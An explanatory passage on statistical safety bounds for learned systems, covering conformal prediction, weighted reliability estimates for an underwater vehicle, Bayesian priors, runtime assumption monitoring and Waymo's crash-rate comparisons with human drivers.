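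Both guarantees still average over situations, so the margin may fail most of the time for a small group such as running children. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, notes that no method can guarantee coverage in every situation from finite calibration data without assumptions about the distribution, and instead bounds how common situations with high miss rates can be. Suppose a margin misses 5% of the time on average. By Markov's inequality, at most 10% of situations can have a miss rate of 50% or more, because otherwise the average would be higher. If the miss rate also has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across situations, Cantelli's inequality lowers that limit from 10% to 1.2%. Colombo shows how to estimate this variation from data.

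### The Delft note

Many safety tests have no margin to calibrate. An engineer simulates n trips, counts the crashes and wants an upper bound on the crash rate q. The Clopper-Pearson bound does this, but several research teams have used conformal prediction instead. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, a technical note from Delft University of Technology, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that this use "does not provide valid safety guarantees". They name three papers: one by Lin and Bansal, one by Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal that relies on the first, and the one by Vincent, Feldman and Schwager. The teams had distinguished Vovk's stronger guarantee from the average one, but they applied it to a problem it doesn't cover.

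Suppose each crash scores 1, each safe trip scores 0, and the margin is the 98th smallest of 99 scores. With at most one crash, the margin is 0 and the prediction is "safe". With two or more, the margin is 1 and the prediction is "safe or crash", which is always right. If the true crash rate is 6%, about 98.4% of calibrations give "safe or crash", and the rest give "safe", which is right only 94% of the time. Vovk's guarantee is that at least 95% of calibrations lead to a prediction with at least 95% coverage. It holds here because most of the predictions are uninformative, and it puts no bound on q.

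If the rank were fixed in advance, an engineer could still treat "safe" as a pass in an acceptance test that allows one failure in 99. The teams wanted a bound for whatever number of crashes they saw, so they chose the rank after seeing the data. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) studied a neural network that estimates the starting positions from which three vehicles can avoid hitting one another. They drew N positions that the network classified as safe, simulated each one, counted k failures and set the tolerated miss rate to (k + 1)/(N + 1). Coppola and Mazo object that Vovk's theorem requires this rate to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Lin and Bansal also state that the safe share of positions follows a Beta distribution, although it is a fixed number for a given network and set of positions.

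The correction is to use a binomial confidence interval such as Clopper and Pearson's. This changes the reasoning but not the main numbers, although the note's wording might suggest otherwise. Lin and Bansal found 731 failures in 3,684,118 simulations and concluded with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the positions were safe. The Clopper-Pearson bound for those counts is also 99.979%, because the inequality they finally use is the Clopper-Pearson formula. The failure bound of Vincent, Feldman and Schwager is also equivalent to Clopper-Pearson, as they point out. The conformal derivation lacks an argument that covers every possible number of failures at once, which the usual proof of the Clopper-Pearson bound supplies.

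Lin and Bansal also search many candidate sets of positions for a large one that passes. When they accepted 99.974% safety instead of 99.999%, for instance, the safe set grew from 0.56 to 0.81 of the volume. Such a search would normally weaken the guarantee, as publishing the best of twenty bounds does, but they set α to 10⁻¹⁶, so even a million candidates would leave the total chance of error at one in ten billion.

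None of the three teams seems to have published a reply. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) came out nine months after the note and repeats the disputed step, setting the tolerated rate from the observed number of failures. The objection doesn't affect Lindemann and colleagues, who fix the rank in advance and calibrate a real distance.

### Pedestrians who react to the robot

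Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements don't change how people walk, which they consider approximately true of a car that drives conservatively. But the margin affects how the car drives. With a smaller margin the car passes closer to people, who may stop, hurry or step aside, and the calibration trajectories then describe people reacting to a car that drove differently. Collecting new data with the smaller margin would produce another margin, which would change the driving again. Their experiments could not show this effect because they used test trajectories collected before the planner ran.

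Lindemann and colleagues suggest making the margin large enough for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. Someone must then specify how far the robot can shift the distribution. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a planner with adaptive conformal prediction, which enlarges the margin after misses and shrinks it after successes, regardless of why the distribution changed. This method guarantees only the share of misses over a long period, so a robot could meet the guarantee even if most of its misses happened when someone was close.

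Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, a paper that Lindemann co-wrote, approach the right margin in stages. The robot starts with a margin large enough to be safe in any case. It drives many times with the same plan while engineers record how people move, and they compute a calibrated margin c from the errors, using the stronger guarantee. Before they reduce the old margin to c, they add an allowance for how people might react to the change. Let κ be the furthest that anyone's path can shift for each metre of change in the margin. When c is below the old margin, the new one is

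r_new = (c + κ · r_old) / (1 + κ).

In a simulation with drones, the starting margin was 8 m, c was about 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, which gives a new margin of 3.82 m. This is 4.18 m smaller, so the other drones' paths can shift by at most 0.6 × 4.18 = 2.51 m, and adding c to that shift gives 3.82 m. Later rounds reduced the margin to about 1 m. The margin did settle, but the proof of convergence doesn't cover this run because it requires κ to be below 1/3.

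In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the method reached the 90% coverage target with a margin that settled near 0.78. Ordinary calibration on data from pedestrians who ignored the car gave a margin of about 0.54, and its coverage fell to almost zero. Recalibrating every round without the allowance also brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds. A pedestrian who leaves the predicted region has not necessarily been hit, since the simulated one moved away from the car. In the drone simulation, none of the methods caused a collision, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other drones having learned to avoid everyone.

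The guarantee holds with 95% confidence for each round separately. Over 20 rounds the 5% error allowances add up to 100%, so a designer who wants every round to be safe has to make each allowance much smaller. The method also needs a value for κ, which requires a limit on how strongly people react to a car. Engineers can estimate that limit from data, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate, whereas ordinary conformal prediction needs no model of human behaviour.

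## An underwater vehicle: weighting failures by how often situations occur

Exact bounds and conformal margins both need test cases drawn from the conditions of use. Engineers often have cases from other conditions, or too few from the situations that matter. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) therefore estimate separately how often each kind of situation occurs and how often the model fails in it. They apply the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that must recognise objects such as pipes and oil barrels.

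### From cells to an upper bound

The method divides the space of possible inputs into m small cells. Let wᵢ be the share of inputs in use that fall into cell i, and qᵢ the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong. The overall failure probability is then

q = Σ wᵢ · qᵢ, with i running from 1 to m.

This equation is exact, but nobody knows the numbers in it. Dong and colleagues estimate them in four steps.

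1. Choose cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label. This relies on an observation about real image collections, that pictures of different classes always differ by some minimum distance.
2. Estimate the shares wᵢ from recorded inputs, which don't need labels. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on each recorded input and adds up the bumps.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the classifier's errors to estimate qᵢ. One labelled image gives the correct answer for its whole cell. In an empty cell, the classifier's own majority vote serves as the correct answer. If a cell contains images with different labels, qᵢ is set to 1.
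4. Multiply each share by its failure probability, add the products, and work out how uncertain the total is.

For the last step, let V(wᵢ) and V(qᵢ) be the variances of the two estimates for a cell. If all the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is

V = Σ [qᵢ² · V(wᵢ) + wᵢ² · V(qᵢ) + V(wᵢ) · V(qᵢ)].

An approximate upper bound at 95% confidence is the estimate of q plus 1.645 · √V. The first term in the brackets is large when the classifier performs poorly in a cell and the cell's frequency is uncertain. The second is large when a common cell has had few tests.

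### One per cent of the images

Suppose engineers sort 1,000 randomly chosen images from past missions into three cells to estimate each cell's share, which serves as its weight. They then run 1,000 tests in each cell.

| Cell | Share of use | Failures in 1,000 tests | Contribution to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 90% | 1 | 0.090% |
| Murky water | 9% | 5 | 0.045% |
| Half-buried object | 1% | 300 | 0.300% |
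| Total | 100% | | 0.435% |

Half-buried objects appear in one image in 100 but cause over two thirds of the failures. Halving the failure rate for these objects would lower q to 0.285%, while halving it in clear water would lower q only to 0.39%. A plain average of the three cells would put the failure rate at 10.2%, but the vehicle will never go on a mission where all three situations are equally common.

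The formula gives a standard error of 0.133 percentage points and an upper bound of 0.65%. If the requirement is 0.5%, the estimate meets it but the bound does not. More testing won't be enough, because the bound would still be 0.59% even if the engineers knew every qᵢ exactly. About half the variance comes from not knowing whether half-buried objects make up 1% of the images, since ten such images in 1,000 could easily have been seven or thirteen. The engineers need more mission recordings, which take little work because nobody has to label every object in them.

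### Published bounds and test errors

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, where they could examine every cell. For one data set, from a challenge by the rail company Siemens Mobility, they divided the square into 62,500 cells. They also made two artificial data sets, one sparse and one dense.

| Data set | Error on test data | Estimated q | Published 97.5% bound | Bound recomputed with √V |
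|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% | about 0.9% |
| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% | about 1.6% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% | about 0.8% |

The published bounds are barely above the estimates. They match the estimate plus 1.96 times the published variance, although the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance. Either the calculation omitted the square root, or the column labelled "variance" contains standard errors. If the square root was omitted, the bounds should be those in the last column.

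A second problem is that the test error for the Siemens and sparse data sets is well above even the recomputed bound. If the test data follow the operational distribution, that error is itself an estimate of q. Small test sets might explain part of the gap, but the majority vote in empty cells is a likely cause. If the classifier mislabels a whole empty cell, its wrong label wins the vote and the method records no failures there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote fails in regions where a model does worse than random guessing, and suggest looking for such regions or paying people to label them.

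On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Adversarial training raised the error on test images from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated q from 31.5% to 9.7%. The ranking reverses because q is estimated from inputs drawn within each cell, which here are images with random noise added to every pixel. Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs in a cell are equally likely. If a real camera rarely produces such noise, the ordinary network may be safer despite its higher estimated q.

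### The vehicle in the tank

The underwater vehicle is a simulated BlueROV2, a small commercial model. It follows a set path through a copy of a laboratory wave tank containing a pipe, a gas tank, a gas canister, an oil barrel, a floating ball and a docking cage. A YOLOv3 network detects these objects. It learned from images of a larger simulated pool so that it would not memorise the tank.

Dong and colleagues start with the harm an error could cause. If the network misclassifies an object, the vehicle may navigate erratically and come too close to it. They place this error in a fault tree, a diagram that traces how component failures combine into a system failure. Engineers could work back from an acceptable rate of close approaches to an acceptable q. The natural standard would be the record of human divers and remote operators, but Dong and colleagues found that such data may not exist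 and urge the industry to collect them.

Each camera image consists of 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers. Even splitting the range of each number in two would produce 2^196,608 cells, far too many to list. Dong and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder, which is related to SMIRK's autoencoder, to compress each image to eight numbers. They estimate the operational distribution in the compressed space, pick a limited number of images at random, and test the detector on small variations of each, within a radius of 0.06.

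On test images, the detector's average precision ranged from 0.843 for the oil barrel to 0.993 for the gas tank, with a mean of 0.917. The paper gives the vehicle's estimated failure probability only as a curve on a graph, and describes the vehicle's operational distribution as relatively flat. The case study shows that engineers can carry out the procedure on images, but it is a poor test of how much the weights matter, because weighting changes little when the distribution is flat.

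### What the estimate takes for granted

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions and acknowledge that several are hard to justify. For example, they assume that the recorded data represent future use, but developers usually collect training data with similar numbers of each object so that the model learns them all. Describing each image with eight numbers may also leave out whatever makes it difficult. Because the tests start from recorded images, they don't cover situations that nobody has recorded.

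Assuming that all the estimates are independent makes the variance easy to calculate, but they can't be quite independent. The shares have to add up to 100%, so an overestimate in one cell means an underestimate elsewhere. Errors in neighbouring cells are also correlated. In the Siemens example, each bump had a width of 0.2 and each cell a width of 0.004, so a single recorded point affected the estimates for thousands of cells. If a weak region covers 100 equal cells whose shares are all too low or all too high together, the standard error of the region's contribution is ten times what the formula gives.

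For images, Dong and colleagues go further and ignore the uncertainty in both the shares and the cell failure rates, counting only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of images. In the three-cell example, uncertainty about one share accounted for half the variance, so this simplification needs a justification for each new system. Dong and colleagues doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. They may be right about methods that reuse labels in this way, but an exact bound from a few thousand labelled images, drawn at random from real missions, needs far fewer assumptions.

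### Credible bounds and the weight of a prior

In their last step, Dong and colleagues treat q as a random quantity with a mean and a variance. For a fixed classifier, q is a fixed number, so this makes most sense in Bayesian statistics, where probability describes what an assessor knows. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution for q and updates it with the test results. After n tests without a failure, the update multiplies the prior weight of each possible value of q by (1 − q)ⁿ, the probability that a system with that failure rate would pass them all. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the posterior distribution.

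A 95% credible bound is the value that q stays below with 95% posterior probability. The assessor can then say that q is below the bound with probability 95%, which would be a fallacy for a confidence bound. The statement is only as good as the prior, however. Here are upper bounds for the same data, 1,000 independent tests without a failure:

| Method | 95% upper bound on q |
|---|---|
| Exact confidence bound | 0.30% |
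| Uniform prior (all values of q equally likely) | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys prior (a standard default) | 0.19% |
| Prior equivalent to 9,000 earlier successes | 0.03% |
| Worst prior, 80% sure that q ≤ 0.1% | 0.26% |
| Worst prior, 50% sure that q ≤ 0.1% | 0.39% |

The fourth row looks ten times better than the first, but its prior alone gave a bound of 0.033%, so the 1,000 tests contributed almost nothing. If the 9,000 successes came from the same version in the same conditions, the claim is sound. If they came from an older version or a simulator, the claim rests on the prior, and the new data don't support it. Readers of a credible bound should therefore ask what it would have been without the new data.

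### The worst prior an assessor can defend

The last two rows come from conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every prior that fits the assessor's partial knowledge and reports the least favourable result. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, recommend it because assessors can seldom justify a complete prior. An engineer may have good reasons to be 80% sure that q is at most 0.1%, but no reason to spread the remaining 20% in any particular way. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses the same example and warns that, with few or no failures, the result is highly sensitive to whatever the assessor adds to this partial knowledge.

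For tests without a failure, the worst prior is easy to find. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that q ≤ ε and wants to show that q ≤ b, where b is larger than ε. The favourable probability θ does least good at ε itself, because a system with that failure rate passes fewer tests than a better one. The remaining 1 − θ does most harm just above b, because a system there is unacceptable but passes more tests than a worse one. The posterior confidence that q ≤ b is therefore at least

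θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.5, ε = 0.1% and 1,000 tests, the assessor can be only 88% sure that q is below 0.30%, which is the exact 95% confidence bound. To be 95% sure, the assessor must raise the bound b to 0.39%.

This also shows why a uniform prior can be too optimistic, as Zhao and colleagues warn. A uniform prior gives almost all its weight to failure rates above 0.30%, but most of that weight is on rates such as 20% or 50%, which a few dozen successes rule out. The worst prior puts its unfavourable weight on the failure rates that are hardest to detect by testing.

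When ε = b, the two powers in the formula cancel, and the confidence stays at θ however many tests the system passes. An assessor who is 80% sure that the system meets the requirement, but can't justify any confidence in a lower failure rate, will still be 80% sure after a million successes. For successful tests to raise that confidence, the assessor needs some prior confidence that the failure rate is lower than the required one.

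Zhao and colleagues look for that confidence in how engineers built and checked the network, including their data collection, training and formal verification. For conventional software, assessors sometimes assign a probability to perfection (q = 0), because developers may have removed every fault. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers of neural networks should also aim for perfection. They note, though, that some images have no single correct label, which leaves an error rate that no classifier can eliminate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects the assumption of perfection for driverless cars, and a prior that depends on it seems hard to defend for most learned models.

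Dong and colleagues suggest that a bound from their cell method could also supply ε and θ. Failure-free missions would then increase the confidence, but they must not be the missions that supplied the estimates, or the same evidence would count twice. An assessor also should not set θ to 95% just because the bound was calculated at that level, since the calculation depends on seven assumptions. If the assessor is only 70% sure that all seven hold, and gives the bound no credit otherwise, θ is 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67%.

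An assessor who can defend strong prior confidence may need much less testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that such confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount. Later theorems relax some of the method's conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* allows the outcome of one test to influence the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers assessors who know how many failures occurred but not whether each was a missed object or a false alarm.

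### Distribution shift as an error in the weights

Even the worst prior gives no protection if the conditions of use change. Zhao and colleagues call this a major challenge for every argument from past operation. The sum over cells shows exactly what goes wrong. If the shares change from wᵢ to wᵢ′ while the failure rate within each cell stays the same, then

change in q = Σ (wᵢ′ − wᵢ) · qᵢ.

Suppose the vehicle from the three-cell example moves to a harbour with 80% clear water, 15% murky water and 5% half-buried objects. Its failure probability nearly quadruples, from 0.435% to about 1.66%.

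Engineers can recalculate q from new shares without repeating the tests. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the shares during operation from the vehicle's image stream, with a detector for sudden changes. Engineers can also add an allowance for such shifts in advance. If at most a fraction δ of use moves from some cells to others, q rises by at most δ times the difference between the highest and lowest qᵢ. For δ = 2%, that is 0.02 × (30% − 0.1%), or about 0.6 percentage points, which would raise the bound in the example from 0.65% to about 1.25%.

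New weights don't help if the failure rates change. For example, if oil instead of sand makes the harbour water murky, qᵢ for the murky-water cell may be wrong even if the cell's share is right. Engineers then have to test again, probably with smaller cells.

### Writing down the weights before testing

In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed that customers and engineers agree on the weights before anyone tests the system. His report, the source of the cat-and-dog example, describes the operational design domain with an ontology. This is a structured list of the things that can occur, their properties and the relations between them. Each combination of properties forms a class with its own probability. If 3/7 of the pets in German photographs are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the class "black dog" has probability 1/7. Testers draw test cases according to these probabilities.

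For railways, the number of combinations is enormous, so Wiesbrock asks engineers only for the frequency of each property by itself and for rules that link properties, such as "snow falls only in cold weather". An algorithm then looks for a joint distribution that follows the rules as closely as the frequencies allow. If it snows 10% of the time and is cold 30% of the time, all the snow can fall in cold weather. If the engineers enter 40% for snow instead, it must be warm and snowy at least 10% of the time, so they know that one of the figures or the rule is wrong.

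Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the domain until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each class. He admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically and recommends dividing as finely as is practical. AI-LOK, a research project on trains, has tried a rudimentary version of this and turned the resulting cases into simulated scenes.

The proposal also deals with tests that a company already has but that don't match the intended use. Testers assign each old case to a class, then multiply its result by the ratio

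(probability of the class in use) / (share of the class in the old tests).

One of the two testers in the earlier example used 900 cats and 100 dogs and measured 94% accuracy. Weighting each cat by 0.63 and each dog by 4.3 gives the correct figure of 90.7%. As Wiesbrock notes, the weighting also changes the statistical significance, and the effect can be large. The new figure depends heavily on only 100 dogs, so its standard error is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 pictures chosen at random. The tester's 1,000 cases therefore give about the same precision as 335 representative ones.

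Every class that occurs in use must have test data, because no ratio can make up for a class without any tests. Wiesbrock states this requirement for the reverse calculation, in which engineers predict the results of an existing test set, but it also applies to re-weighting old results to match use. The old labels must also be detailed enough to separate classes with different failure rates. If they record "dog" but not the colour, and the classifier is much worse on black dogs, the corrected figure can still be wrong.

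Wiesbrock's sample-size formulas treat the agreed probabilities as exact, whereas Dong and colleagues try to include the uncertainty of their shares. For simplicity, he chose uniform distributions for several of the railway probabilities. A bound based on them would be valid for the modelled railway, but whether it applies to a real one depends on how well the probabilities have been checked against real traffic.

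### Checking assumptions while the vehicle is running

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose calculating during a mission how likely a guarantee's assumptions are to still hold. Their example is another underwater vehicle, which inspects a pipeline on the ocean floor. It must follow the pipe at a constant distance and steer around obstacles without losing the pipe. One learned component detects obstacles with a forward sonar, another locates the pipe with a side sonar, and a third steers.

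Before the mission, engineers use formal verification to prove that a mathematical model of the vehicle meets these requirements. The proof depends on six assumptions:

- A1: the vehicle is in one of the states that the proof covers.
- A2: it responds to commands as the model predicts.
- A3: the measured distance to an obstacle is accurate within a set limit.
- A4: so are the measured distance and direction of the pipe.
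- A5: the detector misses no obstacle.
- A6: the detector reports no obstacle that isn't there.

Strong currents can violate A2, and dust in the water can violate several other assumptions. If all the relevant assumptions hold, the proof applies and the mission is safe. If one fails, the mission may still be safe, since a small error in distance often does no harm. The probability that the assumptions hold is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe.

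The bound is tighter if it leaves out assumptions that don't matter at the moment. While the vehicle detects no obstacle, A3 and A6 are irrelevant, because there is no reported distance and no report that could be false. While it does detect one, A5 is irrelevant. (The paper's text explains this correctly, but its formula has A5 and A6 the wrong way round.)

Suppose, with invented figures, that no obstacle is in view and the monitors give 99% for A1, 98% for A2, 97% for A4 and 96% for A5. Multiplying these gives a 90.3% chance that all four assumptions hold, but only if they fail independently. Ruchkin and colleagues expect failures of assumptions about the same component to be dependent, because one blurred sonar image can cause both a missed obstacle and a wrong distance. A safer calculation adds the chances of failure, 1% + 2% + 3% + 4%, and gives at least 90% however the failures are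 related. Including A3 and A6 at 95% each would lower this bound to 80%.

The chance that an assumption is false also adds to a statistical bound on failure, as the chance of an undetected unfamiliar image did for the aircraft. If the failure probability is at most 0.65% when the assumptions hold, and there is a 90% chance that they hold, the overall failure probability could be as high as about 10.6%.

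Ruchkin and colleagues describe plans for the monitors in a position paper but don't measure how well they work. Each monitor has to give calibrated probabilities, which is difficult because the monitor can't observe the true distance to an obstacle and has to infer it from the same sonar data the detector uses. Engineers can check the calibration on recorded missions where they know the true distances, but conditions on those missions may not resemble the murky water or strong current in which the vehicle most needs the monitor.

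## Driverless cars on public roads: bounding rare harm from mileage

The engineers of the underwater vehicle had to estimate how often it would meet each situation. A driverless taxi service has less need to, because all its driving is real use. But the outcomes people fear most are very rare. In *Driving to safety*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel before their record could show that they are as safe as human drivers.

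### 275 million miles without a death

Suppose that deaths occur independently of one another, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The number of deaths in m miles then follows the Poisson distribution, which is what the binomial distribution turns into when there are very many trials and failure in any one is very unlikely. The chance of no deaths in m miles is exp(−λm). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting the chance of a clean record at that rate to 5% gives

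m = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

The rule of three also works with miles in place of tests. If cars drive n miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that the rate of fatal crashes is below about 3/n per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12 and a half years to cover 275 million miles, which would bound the rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles if there were no fatal crashes.

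If the fleet has had k deaths, the upper bound on λ is the value that solves

Σ exp(−λm) · (λm)^i / i! = α, with i running from 0 to k.

It is the Poisson counterpart of the Clopper-Pearson bound. At 95% confidence it gives these distances for a claim of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

| Deaths | λm at the bound | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
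| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.56 billion |

(It is safer to count fatal crashes than deaths, because two deaths in the same crash are not independent.)

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. A fleet that is 20% safer would have a 9% chance. A longer test that tolerates some deaths gives a safe fleet a better chance of passing, but the distance required depends heavily on how safe the fleet is.

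| True fatality rate | Miles for at least an 80% chance of showing that it is below the human rate |
|---|---|
| 80% below human drivers | 580 million |
| 50% below | 1.8 billion |
| 20% below | about 13 billion |

Showing that a fleet's death rate is at least 20% below the human rate would take only 344 million miles if the fleet had no deaths. But a fleet that really is 20% safer will have deaths, and it needs a very long test because its true rate is so close to the limit. The same was true of the robot policies that failed almost 5% of the time.

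*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement over human drivers. A fleet that much safer would average 44 deaths over that distance and would prove its advantage slightly less than half the time. The paper criticizes RAND, the carmaker Volvo and the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye for basing their estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy hardly matters with 44 deaths but matters a great deal with none, as it did for perfect test scores.

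Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale, because the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Ten years later, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has almost covered the first of these distances, mostly by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

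The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. The same team extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

Waymo puts an exact Poisson interval around its crash rate and uses a Clopper-Pearson interval for the percentage reduction. The second works because, if all the Waymo and human crashes go into one list, the number of Waymo crashes among them follows a binomial distribution. If Waymo's share of the list is s, the ratio of its crash rate to the human one is

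(s / (1 − s)) · (human miles / Waymo miles),

so a bound on s converts directly into a bound on the reduction. Human drivers cover so many miles that chance variation in their crash rate is negligible. In Waymo's example, with 34 crashes in 71.1 million driverless miles, the interval hardly changes once the human data exceed 100 million miles.

Waymo shows its intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals and bounds in the following table are calculated from Waymo's crash counts with the exact Poisson method, treating the human crash rate as known. Some of those counts are inferred from Waymo's published percentages and differences. For example, a reduction of 95%, or 55 serious crashes, implies that Waymo's cars had three where human drivers would have had 58.

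| Crashes involving | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval | Lower bound on the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% | 87% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% | 78% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% | 80% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% | 86% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% | 76% |
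| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64% to 92% | 67% |

A guarantee would use the last column. This lowers the reductions for cyclists and motorcyclists by 10 and 15 percentage points, but the reduction for all injuries by only two. For some outcomes, no reduction can be guaranteed. For instance, Waymo had nine head-on collisions that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, but nine events are compatible with a true average of almost 16, which is above 13.

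The first row is based on only three crashes, so a small counting error matters. Waymo takes each crash's severity from police reports and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. If two of the unknown cases turned out to be serious, the lower bound would fall from 87% to 82%.

### Reductions of 100%

For three of the five areas, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had.

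| Area | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | Lower bound on the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 33 | 2 | 94% | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 10 | 0 | 100% | 70% |
| Phoenix | 9.5 | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | 100% | 16% |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | 100% | none |

The 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta is compatible with a serious-crash rate about 60% higher than human drivers'. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of no serious crashes there. San Francisco has by far the best evidence, although its headline figure is lower.

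### Fatal crashes

Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category but doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At most three of the crashes it counted could have been fatal. If none was, the upper bound is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and if all three were, it is 2.86. Even 1.10 is just above the 1.09 that RAND used.

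By 2024 the national rate had changed to 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 250 million miles without a death would be enough to pass. But neither national figure is the right standard for a city taxi, because both include motorways and country roads. A proper comparison would use local fatal crashes, for which Waymo has published human benchmarks.

It seems odd to withhold a bound until the result is statistically significant. A wide bound is still valid, and it would show readers how little anyone yet knows about deaths. Federal crash reports record whether a crash was fatal, so outsiders can look for fatal cases, but they have to match those cases to the right mileage and benchmark themselves.

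The fleet adds about 50 million miles each quarter. If it keeps to that pace and its true fatality rate is 80% below 1.09, it will probably have enough miles to show that its rate is below that figure around the end of 2027.

### Building a human benchmark

Estimating the human crash rate takes more judgement than estimating Waymo's. Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and mileage estimates from state databases, then keep only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates.

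Comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers requires counting the same thing for both. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo's crash count includes every crash involving one of its cars, so the second rate is the fair comparison. Using the first rate would make a fleet of average safety look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers.

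The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, and its lower bound would be 70% instead of 80%. Waymo has no confidence interval for the 32%, which combines several sources, and acknowledges that the figure may differ between cities. It does not correct for under-reporting of serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

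Location makes a larger difference. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, and taxis spend a lot of time in dense, crash-prone districts. After weighting, the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the estimated crashes that human drivers would have had. If San Francisco's benchmark for serious crashes were double the true rate, the lower bound for all five areas combined would fall from 87% to 81%.

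These benchmarks also change over time. In the previous edition of Waymo's data, which ended in March 2026, the San Francisco benchmark was 0.44 serious crashes per million miles. Three months later it was 0.39. If Waymo didn't revise the older data, the 15 million miles it added in between were on streets where human drivers have serious crashes about half as often as on its earlier routes.

None of these uncertainties seems large enough to overturn the main results. The human benchmark would have to be about seven times too high before the lower bound for serious crashes reached zero, and about five times too high for injury crashes. The result for rear-end collisions is less secure. Waymo had 88 with injuries against an expected 169, a reduction of 48% with a lower bound of 38%. Without the correction for under-reporting, the reduction falls to 23% and the lower bound to 9%.

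Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. That alone doesn't mean Waymo is bad at avoiding them because, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains, when the rates of some crash types fall by a larger percentage than the total, the other types make up a larger share of crashes, even if they have also become rarer.

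### An outside check, and the critics

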